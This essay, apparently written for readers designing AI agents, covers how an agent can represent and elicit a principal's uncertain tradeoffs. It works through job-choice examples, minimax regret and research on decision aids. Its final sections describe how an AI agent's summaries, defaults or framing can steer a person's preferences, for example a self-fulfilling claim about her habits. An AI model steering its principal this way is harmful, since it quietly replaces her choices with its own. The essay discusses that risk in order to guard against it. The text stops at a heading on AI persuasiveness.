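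The general form of this idea comes from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. They represent a person by a set U of utility functions, which are formulas that score outcomes, instead of by a single one. She ranks an uncertain prospect p at least as high as another, q, if and only if

E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

where E_p(u) is the average score of p's possible outcomes according to u, weighted by their probabilities. If some functions in U favor p and others favor q, she doesn't rank the two. Dubra and colleagues prove that transitive preferences have a representation of this kind, whether or not they are complete, as long as they satisfy independence and a technical condition of continuity. In the 2002 working paper of the same title, they say it is less evident that rationality requires completeness than that it requires transitivity.

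*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues that a person's answers change systematically with how someone presents the options, so a complete ranking with random error added describes them poorly. If her answers varied only randomly around a true value, a range might seem unnecessary. Even with systematic changes, she might still have a definite rate that one method distorts. The range would then describe the agent's ignorance, and it would be wide enough only if it included her true rate.

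The working paper also shows that some single utility function will agree with all of a person's definite preferences. In the example, a rate of $4,000 would do. But nobody can recover the preferences from that function. An agent that stored only the $4,000 could not distinguish the decisions she had settled from those it was settling for her. For much the same reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that AI systems represent people's values with ranges or several separate scores, so that the agent can point out the hard choices.

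### Four jobs

Suppose the principal is choosing among four jobs, and the agent scores each by

V = w × money + (1 − w) × time

with salaries running from $80,000 to $100,000 and free hours from 20 to 30 a week, as before. Her weight on money, w, could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. At 0.3 a weekly free hour is worth about $4,700 a year to her, and at 0.6 it is worth about $1,300.

| Job | Salary and free hours | Scores for money and time | V if w = 0.3 | V if w = 0.6 | Maximum regret |
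|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $98,000, 22 hours | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| B | $92,000, 26 hours | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| C | $86,000, 28 hours | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| D | $90,000, 25 hours | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

B pays more than D and leaves more free time, so B *dominates* D, meaning it is better at every possible weight. The agent can drop D without asking her anything. C is the best job if w is below 0.4, meaning an hour is worth more than $3,000 a year to her. A is best if w is above about 0.57, meaning an hour is worth less than $1,500 a year to her. B is best in between.

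The last column shows the most she could lose by taking each job:

MR(x) = the largest value of V(y) − V(x), for any job y and any w from 0.3 to 0.6

A's regret is largest at w = 0.3, where C scores 0.65 and A scores 0.41, a difference of 0.24. The *minimax regret* rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, here B. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) explains that the rule is appealing because it limits the loss from a recommendation even when the best option is unknown. If the agent chooses B, the principal loses at most 0.05.

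B's lead depends partly on the units. The maximum regrets for B and C are 0.05 and 0.12 in points of V, but about $3,300 and $4,000 a year in dollars. The dollar figures are proportionally much closer because a point of V is worth more dollars when money has little weight.

Under this rule, adding an option that the agent would not choose can also change its recommendation, and psychologists have criticized people for much the same behavior. For example, a fifth job might pay $82,000 and leave 30 free hours. It scores 0.73 if w is 0.3, so B's maximum regret rises to 0.13, while C's stays at 0.12. The agent now recommends C instead of B, although it would not choose the fifth job, whose maximum regret is 0.16.

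Using a range of weights can also lead to strange conclusions about gambles. Suppose another employer will assign her by lot to one of two teams, one with $98,000 and 23 free hours and the other with $87,000 and 29. She can't rank either job against B. On average, though, they pay $500 more than B and leave the same 26 hours, so the gamble has a higher expected score at every weight. The formula of Dubra and colleagues therefore implies that she prefers the gamble to B, even though neither job it could give her is one she prefers to B. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that such conflicts arise whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, and proposes giving up the independence condition. Until theorists agree, an agent facing such a gamble should probably describe both possible results to her instead of relying on the average.

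### The question worth asking

If the agent can ask one question, it should ask her to choose between B and C. B has the smallest maximum regret, and C is the job that would make her regret B most. *Minimax regret based elicitation* calls this the "current solution" strategy and reports that it had worked well with few questions in several earlier tests.

To compare B and C, the agent asks whether she would give up $6,000 a year for two more free hours a week. If she says yes, w is below 0.4 and C is best. If she says no, w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and B's maximum regret falls to 0.02. Comparing A with B or C is less useful. If she prefers B to A, her weight could still be 0.3 and B's maximum regret would still be 0.05. If she prefers C to A, the agent can't get the maximum regret below 0.05. Asking her to choose between A and D would help almost as much as asking about B and C, even though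 D can't be her best job, because her answer shows whether w is above or below about 0.43. If she prefers A, the agent can choose B and limit her regret to 0.02, and if she prefers D, it can choose C and limit her regret to about 0.01. The agent would learn nothing from comparing D with B or C, since neither is worse than D at any weight in the range.

An agent with a probability for each weight can calculate the average loss instead of the worst-case loss, as *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) does. If every weight from 0.3 to 0.6 is equally likely, taking B without asking costs her about $535 a year on average, and asking the question about B and C reduces that loss by about $500.

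People make mistakes when two options are close. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by treating each answer as correct only to within a margin. With a margin of 0.02, her choice of C over B would show only that w is below 0.44, and choosing C could then leave her worse off by at most 0.02. But a margin that small doesn't cover the gap between her choices and her matching answers. If she picks C but then names an amount for the two hours that implies B, the agent has learned very little about w and should leave the range as wide as it was.

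### Three hundred decisions

A long-horizon agent might make 300 such decisions in a year, most of them much less important than choosing a job. A rule that works well for one decision can take a lot of effort to apply to all of them.

An agent that acts only on dominance will never go against her preferences, but it will rarely act. If it knows nothing about her weights, it can choose an option only when that option is at least as good as the alternatives on every attribute. When attributes vary independently, one option dominates the other in half of all pairs with two attributes, but in only one pair in 16 with five. With five attributes, the agent would settle about 19 of the 300 decisions and return 281 to her, which would take her more than nine hours at two minutes each.

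Minimizing maximum regret always produces a choice, so it takes none of her time. It limits the loss from each decision, but the losses don't cancel out. If her weight on money is really 0.3, the agent's compromises will keep giving her too much money and too little time. A loss of $10 per decision adds up to $3,000 over the year.

An agent usually does better to ask the principal only when her answer could change the choice enough to matter. *UCP-Networks* (2013) describes a procedure that stops asking when the maximum regret is low enough or when no question would reduce it by more than the question costs. Suppose each question costs the principal $2 in time and annoyance, and a bad choice could lose her up to $1 in each of 270 decisions and up to $100 in each of another 30. Asking about every decision costs $600, while never asking could cost $3,270. Asking about only the 30 large decisions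 costs at most $330, made up of $60 for the questions and up to $270 in losses from the small decisions.

However, applying this procedure to one decision at a time misses questions whose answers would help with many decisions. None of the 270 small decisions justifies a $2 question on its own, but if they all involve the same tradeoff, a single question about it could save her much more than $2 over the year.

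An agent may need to ask only a manageable number of questions. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) studies series of linked decisions. Its system found a nearly optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions, although it needed more to prove that the plan was nearly optimal. An agent may therefore act well for some time before it can confirm that its plan is good.

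Zilberstein and colleagues needed about 40 questions per person to learn how people want the United States to allocate donor hearts. They asked people to compare long-run results of the whole system, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant. Earlier researchers had mostly asked which of two patients should come first, an approach that Zilberstein and colleagues say confuses means with ends. The results people compared were hypothetical and didn't have to be achievable, so the weights inferred from their answers could apply to whatever policies became possible later. Judged by those weights, a policy designed to fit them did 95 percent as well as the best policy in hindsight, while the current policy did 66 percent as well. But the study doesn't show that the same people would give the same weights a month later.

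An agent could use this approach by asking its principal about whole years, for example whether she would rather finish the year with another $2,000 or another 40 evenings at home. It may need to ask more questions when the options change. If she has told the agent that she prefers B to C, it can choose among the four jobs with a maximum regret of 0.02. If she must then choose between $100,000 with 20 free hours and $80,000 with 30, her weight could still be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and either job could leave her with a regret of 0.2.

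The agent can also put off the problem by keeping her options open. It can book refundable fares, take a short lease or ask an employer for another week. This makes sense when she is likely to know more later, for example after a trial month of working from home. Otherwise she pays for flexibility she won't use, and an extra $25 on each of 100 bookings a year comes to $2,500. Waiting can also favor what she already has. The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that people with incomplete preferences keep what they have unless something is definitely better. An agent that followed this rule could keep her in the same job for a decade, turning down dozens of offers she might have been glad to take.

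### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Asking more questions helps only if the principal has an answer to give. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such pairs *incommensurable*. A slightly improved legal career is better than the original one but still not better than the musical career, so the two original careers can't have been equally good. Ruth Chang named this reasoning the *small-improvement argument*. It is the same test as the earlier $500 raise, applied to how good the options are instead of to what someone prefers.

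A range of weights produces the same pattern. If C's employer raises the salary by $500, C is still better than B at some weights and worse at others. The raise has to exceed about $3,300 for C to be better at every weight in the range.

Philosophers disagree about why the pattern arises. Some think one career is better and we don't know enough to tell which. John Broome attributes it to vagueness. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting his hairs won't settle the matter. Similarly, it may be indeterminate which career is better.

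Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be *on a par*, which is a fourth way to compare besides better, worse and equal. Her examples include careers in accounting and skydiving. In a series of accounting careers, each paid slightly less than the one before, the last could be clearly worse than skydiving, and so comparable with it. Chang thinks that a small difference in pay can't determine whether a career is comparable with skydiving. If so, every career in the series is comparable with skydiving, including the first. Critics have asked whether this is like arguing that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains are removed one at a time.

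How an agent can help depends on why the principal can't rank the two careers. If she lacks facts, the agent can find out what lawyers earn or arrange for her to talk to a musician. If the comparison is vague, or the careers are on a par, further research will take up her time without showing that either is better. Whether she can then justifiably pick either one depends on the theory of choice. Amartya Sen distinguishes *optimizing*, which requires an option at least as good as every other, from *maximizing*, which requires only that no other option is better. Maximizing permits either career. Chang thinks it permits too much if two options can't be compared at all, but she accepts a free choice between options on a par.

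Some comparisons may be wrong for the agent to attempt. Raz considers someone offered a large sum to leave her spouse for a month. Most people would find the offer insulting, and he argues that refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what it takes to have it. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than any amount of money. If an agent asked its principal what she would charge to miss a visit to her father, she might name a figure, but she might also be offended, with good reason.

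### Permissible steps to a worse job

If an agent may choose either of two jobs that the principal can't rank, it can make a series of permissible choices that leaves her worse off. Suppose she starts in job B and a new offer arrives each year:

| Year | Job | Salary | Free hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | $92,000 | 26 |
| 2 | C | $86,000 | 28 |
| 3 | Slightly worse version of B | $91,000 | 26 |
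| 4 | Slightly worse version of C | $85,000 | 28 |

Each job is better than the previous one at some weights between 0.3 and 0.6 and worse at others, so the agent never acts against a definite preference. Yet by the third year she works the same hours as in the first for $1,000 less, and the agent could keep making such switches indefinitely. An agent that picked a new weight from the range for every decision would be especially likely to do this.

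Nien-hê Hsieh replied in 2007 that the reasons for choosing a career also count against constantly switching, because nobody succeeds at law or music without staying with it. The argument is persuasive for careers, but it is little help to an agent choosing between insurance policies or phone contracts.

Broome thinks that someone who chooses law over music has also decided against any worse career in music. She can change her mind later, but she has to disown her earlier choice, and it would be puzzling if she endorsed both choices at once. An agent can't disown a decision on its principal's behalf, so it should check with her before it reverses one. Chang holds that when two options are on a par, a person can give herself a new reason to stick with one by committing herself to it. It isn't obvious that an agent can do this for someone else, because if it picks the legal career arbitrarily,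 she hasn't committed herself to anything.

A more mechanical remedy is for the agent to remember what she has given up. When she can't rank the options, the agent refuses any that is worse than one she could have kept. It would turn down the $91,000 job in the third year, because she gave up the same job at $92,000. It could still accept the $91,000 job if C became intolerable and that job was definitely better. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, by Sami Petersen, develops a formal rule with a similar purpose and derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences avoids sequences of choices that foreseeably leave it worse off. *Pick the sugar*, by the philosopher Seamus Bradley, also argues that someone with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, although what they may choose is then less closely tied to what they prefer.

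The simplest remedy is to pick one weight in the range and keep using it. At w = 0.45, which makes a free hour worth about $2,400 a year, the agent takes B and turns down the other three jobs in the table. A fixed weight also prevents the $120 mistake with the cleaner, provided the hours are the same good. The agent would use this rate to keep its own choices consistent, without claiming that the rate is hers.

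Both remedies can make a principal look more decided than she is. Suppose the agent moves her from B to C to break a tie, then refuses the $91,000 job because of that move. Its records now suggest that she values a free hour at $3,000 or more, when she only ever had a range from about $1,300 to $4,700. If the agent later learns from these records, it will treat the tie-break as evidence about her. To avoid this, it has to mark which choices followed from her preferences and which it made only because it had to choose something.

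## How can a person be helped to settle tradeoffs, and do the results last?

An agent that labels its tie-breaks still has to make one each time a tradeoff comes up. If the same tradeoff comes up every week, the principal may prefer to spend an evening settling it. Decision analysts have helped people do this for decades, often describing their work as measuring preferences the client already has. But if people often construct their preferences while answering the analyst's questions, the analyst is helping to build those preferences.

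Gregory and colleagues compare the two views of the job to the work of an archaeologist, who uncovers what is already in the ground, and an architect, who builds something that has to stand up. They wanted designers of environmental surveys to work as architects. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the comparison by proposing a "building code", guidelines for avoiding common faults in how people construct preferences. A real building code rules out methods that tend to fail but leaves the number of rooms to the owner. Similarly, an analyst can insist that a client consider everything she cares about without telling her how much each thing should matter to her.

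Payne and colleagues add that the code has to suit its purpose, which may be design or prediction. Suppose a shop puts the price in large print and the running costs in small print. If an agent wants to predict what the principal will buy there, it should ask her under the same conditions, since the small print will affect her in the shop too. If it is helping her decide what to buy, it should make the running costs as easy to see as the price.

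### What makes a procedure defensible

If people have no dollar value for clean air until someone asks for one, an analyst can't check the answer against an earlier value. Gregory and colleagues turn instead to Herbert Simon's distinction between substantive and procedural rationality, roughly the difference between reaching the right decision and reaching a decision in a sensible way. They propose five criteria for the process. The criteria were meant for surveys that put a price on pollution damage, but most of them apply equally well to an agent with one principal:

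- The procedure should cover all the kinds of value at stake. People who have to give one overall figure tend to lose track of some of them, so it is better to ask about the parts.
- It should give people little reason to refuse. Many residents won't say what they would pay to clean up a lake because they don't think they should have to pay. They may still be willing to say what the lake is worth.
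- It should leave out irrelevant considerations. People may demand more for a spill by a company they detest, but the American law on such damage ignores who was to blame.
- It should separate facts from values. Biologists can estimate how many fish will die, and residents can then say how much that matters. An agent can look up train times, but only the principal can say how much she minds the journey.
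- It should ask the question that the decision depends on. What residents would pay to prevent the next spill is limited by their own incomes, which have nothing to do with what the polluter owes for the last one.

A procedure could meet all five criteria and still give different results on different days, so meeting them is better seen as a minimum requirement than as proof that the answer is right.

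### Listing what matters

One fault that Payne and colleagues identify is that people judge their options by objectives they would not consider the most important on reflection. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how many objectives people leave out. They asked MBA students to list everything that mattered to them in a decision, such as choosing a summer internship. The students then ticked the relevant items on a prepared list of about 30 and matched these to the items they had written.

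The 28 students in the internship study were choosing an internship at the time. They had a week to think, a reminder partway through, and encouragement to consult other people. They ticked 14.8 objectives on average but had thought of fewer than half of them. They rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9, not far below the 7.4 for those they had listed. In another of the studies, students in a weekend MBA program listed their main reasons for choosing a business school, then ranked their main reasons a week later. For 35 percent, the top reason was not on their original list.

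It is easy to tick a box, though, and a prepared list may give people new concerns as well as remind them of old ones. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, provide better evidence on this point, because they had students add to their lists before seeing any prepared items. The 295 students in their largest experiment first listed 6.4 objectives for an internship on average. The number they then added depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

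| Second request | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| People usually miss more than half; add any others | 2.77 |
| The same warning; add at least three | 3.08 |
| The same warning; add at least six | 3.90 |
| The same warning; add at least nine | 4.87 |

Overall, students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9), so they don't seem to have been padding their lists. Examples were less helpful. In a separate experiment, students who first saw four sample objectives later recognized 10.8 relevant ones that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no examples.

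An agent should therefore ask the principal for her own list, tell her that it is probably only half complete, and ask her to double it. It should wait until she has done this before showing her what other people care about when they choose a job. A longer list isn't always better, since people give a concern more total weight once it is split into parts. The experiments ended with the ratings, so they don't show whether the students went on to choose better internships.

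### Weighing the swings

Suppose the principal is choosing between two job offers. She first lists pay, free time and prospects, then adds seeing her father on her second attempt. The offers have equal prospects, so the agent needs to ask about only the other three. It gives each a measurable range: salary from $80,000 to $100,000 a year, free hours from 20 to 30 a week, and visits to her father from zero to four a month. Gregory and colleagues recommend choosing ranges wide enough to cover every realistic possibility and then keeping them fixed. Keeping them fixed matters because people adjust their weights too little when a range changes.

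The agent also checks whether the attributes are independent by asking whether an extra free hour would matter as much to her if she could never visit her father. She says it wouldn't, because she mainly wants the time to see him. The agent has been counting the same good twice, so it redefines free hours as the hours left after her visits. Gregory and colleagues treat attributes that aren't independent as a possible sign that the list is missing an attribute.

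The agent should find out whether the principal is willing to make this kind of comparison before asking her for any weights. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, warns that people who are offended by a tradeoff may refuse to answer, or may answer without considering the amounts involved. He recommends asking for explicit permission first. If the principal won't weigh seeing her father against other things, the agent can ask how many visits she needs and compare only the jobs that allow them.

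Few people have practiced assigning weights, so Anderson and Clemen proposed a training stage in their 2013 paper, *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*. The decision maker first applies a set of values she is given to tasks unrelated to her own decision, then practices on a decision she knows well, and then turns to the real one. When they tried this with two managers of oyster habitat, the managers' weights appeared to be free of the prominence effect seen in the highway safety problem. Two people are too few to show how often the training would work, but an agent could easily copy it. It could describe someone who values a weekly free hour at $2,000 a year and ask the principal which of two jobs that person should take. That question has a right answer, so it tests whether the principal understands the method before she uses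 it on her own life.

For the real decision, the agent asks her to imagine a job that is worst on all three attributes, with $80,000, 20 free hours and no visits. It then asks which one she would raise to its best level if she could raise only one. She picks the visits, and the agent gives that change 100 points. She says the full improvements in salary and free hours would each be worth half as much to her, so each gets 50. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for visits, 0.25 for salary and 0.25 for free hours.

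The four visits are worth twice the $20,000 salary range, or $40,000 a year. If every visit counts equally, each monthly visit is worth $10,000 a year. The ten free hours are worth $20,000, so each is worth $2,000 a year.

Gregory and colleagues recommend many consistency checks at this stage. For example, if a client says that one change is twice as good as a second, and the second is four times as good as a third, the analyst asks whether the first is eight times as good as the third. The principal's answers imply that the four visits are worth twice as much as the ten hours, and she confirms this when the agent asks her directly.

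### When two answers disagree

The agent has now checked her answers within one method, but a preference reversal would show up only if it asked in another way. So it uses matching. It describes a job that pays $100,000 and leaves time for one visit a month, then asks what salary would make an otherwise identical job with three visits just as good. Her weights imply $80,000, but she says $92,000, which makes the two extra visits worth $8,000 instead of $20,000. She also says she would give up $6,000 a year for one more free hour a week, three times what her weights imply.

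The agent shows her these figures side by side instead of averaging them. She can immediately explain why the two figures for the visits differ. The first set of questions started from never seeing her father, and the second started from one visit a month. The first visit matters far more to her than the others, so both answers were right, and the agent was wrong to assume that every visit counted equally. If the fourth visit is worth $2,000 and the second and third are worth $8,000 together, the first is worth $30,000.

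She has no such explanation for the free hours. The agent tells her that $2,000 a year comes to about $38 an hour, and $6,000 to about $115. She decides that $115 is more than she would really pay, but that $38 is too little when she is so often tired. She settles on $3,000 a year, about $58 an hour, and says she is sure of it only to within $500 either way.

She can now compare her two offers:

| | Near her father | Better paid | Advantage of the job near her father |
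|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $84,000 | $96,000 | −$12,000 |
| Visits a month | 3 | 1 | +$8,000 |
| Free hours a week | 26 | 24 | +$6,000 |
| Total | | | +$2,000 |

If an hour is worth anywhere from $2,500 to $3,500 a year to her, the job near her father is better by $1,000 to $3,000. At her original $2,000, the offers would have tied. Gregory and colleagues recommend a last step of varying the numbers to see which ones affect the result. If the two extra visits were worth $6,000 instead of $8,000, and an hour were worth $3,000, the offers would tie. The agent should therefore ask about the visits again before it recommends a job.

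*Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, 1990) describes two "public value forums" in West Germany, where selected members of the public considered the country's long-term energy policy. The researchers asked participants for intuitive judgments and also built a multiattribute model from their values. The two conflicted substantially, and participants were eager to remove the inconsistencies and did so during the forum. In the process, they tended to move toward more moderate policies.

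That result is encouraging, but people who compromise between two conflicting answers often end up with a moderate one, whether or not they have a good reason to. The principal's $3,000 is also a compromise between two figures. An agent can partly check for this by asking her what made her change her mind. Her reason for valuing the first visit more than the others would make sense to someone who had never seen the numbers. Her reason for picking $3,000 is much vaguer, so the agent should be more willing to ask about it again.

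The agent should record her reasons, along with the date, the ranges and the answers she rejected. If her father later moves in with her, the reasons will show that her old rate for visits no longer applies. If she gets a less tiring job, they will show that the agent should ask again about the free hours. The final weights alone wouldn't show which of them were out of date.

### Do the answers last?

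By far the largest tests of this kind of help come from medicine. *Patient decision aids* are booklets, videos or websites that describe a health decision, explain the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out how much these matter to them. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. Most of the trials were on decisions about heart treatment, cancer or mental health.

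In the 21 trials that measured whether people made an informed choice that matched their values, those who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to do so. If 40 in 100 people would make such a choice without an aid, about 70 would with one. The reviewers rate this evidence as moderate certainty. They are more confident that aids reduce people's uncertainty about their values, by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. But 22 trials found no difference in how much people regretted their decisions.

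Patients' choices may match their values better because they work out what matters to them and choose accordingly, or because they lean toward a treatment and then rate its advantages as more important. The students choosing between jobs shifted their ratings in this second way, and the ratings had mostly returned to normal within a week. The aids also give patients facts, which may account for most of the improvement. Holly Witteman and colleagues separated the effect of facts from that of help with values in a 2021 meta-analysis of exercises designed specifically to clarify values. These exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by about 4 percentage points. Methods based on multicriteria decision analysis, the family that includes the principal's swing weights, did best.

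The Cochrane review's outcomes do not include whether patients keep the same values afterward. Another review, *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction Among Patients* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), examines those three outcomes for people with cancer. Of the 43 studies in *Measuring decision aid effectiveness for end-of-life care*, 17 focused on *decisional conflict*, meaning how uncertain and torn a person feels about a choice. Good results on these outcomes do not show that a patient will still want the same thing in six months.

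Research on *advance directives* tests more directly whether stated preferences last. These are written instructions about the treatment a person would want if she became too ill to decide, so they are useful only if she would still agree with them later. In 2014, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed 24 studies in which people stated their preferences about end-of-life treatment more than once. In 17 of these studies, more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same. This is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem, because people who answered yes or no at random would give the same answer half the time.

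Preferences for refusing a treatment generally lasted better than preferences for receiving one, and people who had done some advance planning were more consistent. Planning may have settled their views, or people with settled views may be more likely to plan. Telling which is true would require an experiment that randomly assigns some people to plan and others not to.

The preference a person states can also depend on when they are asked. In a study published in 2006, Peter Ditto and colleagues interviewed older adults before a hospital stay, soon after it, and again some months later. Participants wanted less life-sustaining treatment just after leaving hospital than they had before, but later returned to roughly their earlier views. A directive written in the first weeks at home would have recorded a temporary preference. That preference was not obviously worse, since the patients' knowledge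 of what being in hospital is like was freshest then. An agent that receives two such answers should keep both and ask again, instead of replacing the old answer with the new one.

People are also bad at judging whether their own views have changed. In 2008, Stefanie Sharman and colleagues asked people to recall the end-of-life decisions they had made a year earlier. Those who had changed their minds often remembered having held their current view then. So an agent learns little by asking its principal whether she has changed her mind about her free hours. It should ask her the original questions again without showing her the old answers, and then let her compare the two sets.

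### Success without an answer key

An agent's prediction is easy to check against the choice the principal eventually makes. But if she had no rate for free hours before the agent asked, the $3,000 she settled on can't be checked in the same way. Her satisfaction with the procedure is weak evidence that it helped, since people can feel surer of their preferences without becoming more consistent, as happened with the students who practiced on easy choices. Later regret is also unreliable, because it depends partly on luck. If the company fails, she may regret taking the job near her father even if she chose well given what she knew.

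Gregory and colleagues discuss a broader standard that psychologists call *construct validity*. When researchers can't check a measurement directly, they look at whether it behaves as it should in many different tests. The principal's rate should respond to things that matter, such as how many hours she would gain, and stay the same when only the wording changes. Gregory and colleagues found that conventional environmental surveys did fairly well on some of these tests. For example, different methods of valuing the same resource usually agreed to within about 50 percent. But the surveys did poorly on others, partly because of the endowment effect.

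A fair trial of the procedure would compare people who went through it with similar people who only answered the questions. Suppose both groups value a weekly free hour at $2,000 a year on average when they make choices, and at $6,000 when they give matching answers. By the end of the evening, the procedure narrows this $4,000 gap to $500 in the group that went through it. Six months later, researchers ask both groups about new jobs, using both methods and without reminding them of their earlier answers. If the gap is still about $500 in the group that had help, the procedure has given people a rate they can use. If the gap is $4,000 in both groups, the procedure made people consistent only temporarily.

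Even in the better case, some people ought to have changed their rates. Someone who has had a child since the first session may value her free time much more, and an unchanged answer would be more worrying than a new one. Researchers should also ask what has happened in people's lives since the first session, and count a change against the procedure only if the person can't connect it to anything.

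### Language models as interviewers

Keeney and colleagues concluded that their forums were too expensive and slow to use with large samples of the public. A language model can interview people cheaply, whenever and as often as they like. In 2023, Belinda Li and colleagues had language models question people for a few minutes about topics such as which articles they would like to read. Another model then used the answers to predict each person's decisions in new cases. Its predictions were often better than those it made from instructions people wrote themselves, and people said the interviews took less effort than writing instructions. Some also said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of, as the students' second attempts at their lists had.

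In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman used a chatbot for something closer to clarifying values. It asked 500 Americans how an AI system should respond to people with difficult personal questions, such as those about abortion, and helped them put into words what they thought mattered in such a situation. About 89 percent felt the process had represented them well.

Both experiments measured results soon after the interview. Li and colleagues tested whether the answers predicted other decisions from the same session, and Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the process. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment also tested predictions only within a single session. None of these designs can show whether a person would give a new interviewer the same answers a month later. That test would be easy to add, since the model could conduct the second interview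 too. It would need to start without any record of the first, or it might lead the person back to their old answers by asking the same follow-up questions.

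## When does helping someone form preferences become steering them?

The first interviewer may have shaped a person's answers even if a second interviewer gets the same ones a month later. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised this problem for medicine in an unpublished 1991 paper that Slovic describes. Patients had traditionally left decisions to their doctors, but enlightened doctors were moving to "shared decision making", in which the doctor informs and advises and the patient decides. This is supposed to respect the patient's autonomy and protect the doctor from being accused of imposing a treatment.

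MacLean argues that this rationale fails if the doctor's explanations and questions help create the patient's preference. The doctor then can't defend the patient's consent as a report of what she already wanted, and he should help construct her preferences consciously and without dominating her. MacLean offers no simple guidelines for this, but thinks it takes a more involved conversation than doctors and patients normally have.

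A 2013 trial by Scott Halpern and colleagues shows that a small influence can steer people's choices. They gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three versions of an advance directive. Comfort-oriented care was chosen by 77 percent of patients when that box was already ticked, 61 percent when no box was ticked, and 43 percent when the box for life-extending care was ticked. If the groups were alike, which box was already ticked determined the choice for at least 34 percent of patients.

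MacLean's argument doesn't undermine consent as a way of giving permission. A patient who made up her mind an hour ago can authorize an operation, just as the principal can authorize her agent to book flights it can't be sure she would pick. But the patient's permission means less if the doctor could have got the opposite answer by printing the form differently.

### Explaining a choice you didn't make

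People can also come to prefer something because they believe they have already chosen it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a third of these swaps, even counting people who didn't say until the end that something had seemed strange. In the other cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made.

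They then chose from all the pairs again. They picked the same face as before in 93 percent of the ordinary trials where they had explained their choice, but in only 57 percent of trials with a swap. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 44 percent, so they more often picked the face they had originally rejected. This last figure is a less reliable measure of the swap's effect, since people may have missed swaps mostly when they had little preference between the faces.

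A second experiment tested whether people came to like a face because they had looked at it for longer. Twenty participants held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it, and still picked their original choice 78 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent in a group that experienced swaps. The difference is only just statistically significant, but other evidence also suggests that believing you chose something matters. Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations after telling them that the options had flashed by too quickly to see. The screen had really shown nonsense symbols, but people later gave higher ratings to the destinations they had "chosen". According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, this didn't happen when they believed that a computer had made the choice.

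Political opinions can shift in the same way. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues had 140 people rate their agreement with 12 policy proposals from 0 to 100. The survey software then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected 48 percent of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. When they answered again on paper a few minutes later, they switched sides on 73 percent of the issues where they had accepted an altered answer. A week later, they were on the opposite side from their original answer on 41 percent of the issues where they had accepted the alteration and 10 percent of those where they had corrected it.

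People were more likely to accept false answers on issues where they felt less sure, so this comparison overstates the effect. Across all altered answers, including the corrected ones, opinions moved about 13 points more than on unaltered issues after a few minutes and about 5 points more after a week. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the main findings. The effect may fade sooner with faces, since *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found none after a week.

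### "You usually prefer shorter hours"

An agent that describes its principal's habits to her gives her feedback about her choices. Suppose she has faced 20 close decisions between pay and free time and has chosen free time in 10 of them. The agent gives too much weight to a recent run of free-time choices and tells her, "You usually prefer shorter hours." If she believes it and chooses free time in 14 of the next 20, she will have chosen it in 24 of 40. The statement will then be true, and the agent will be more confident in it.

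The comparison with the experiments isn't exact, because participants saw what looked like a record of an answer they had just given, while the principal can challenge a generalization. But Strandberg and colleagues found that people were most likely to correct false answers when their real opinions were both extreme and confident. So the principal will probably notice if her agent is wrong about something she is sure of, and is more likely to be misled about tradeoffs she hasn't settled.

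Asking her to explain herself could make this worse. Strandberg and colleagues had half their participants give reasons for the answers they saw. These participants corrected slightly more of the false answers, though the difference could be due to chance. When they accepted a false answer, they moved about 10 points further toward it than people who had only read it aloud. An agent should therefore ask for her reasons before it summarizes what she prefers. It can also limit itself to specific facts she can check, such as "You turned down two jobs with long hours last year".

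### How persuasive AI systems are

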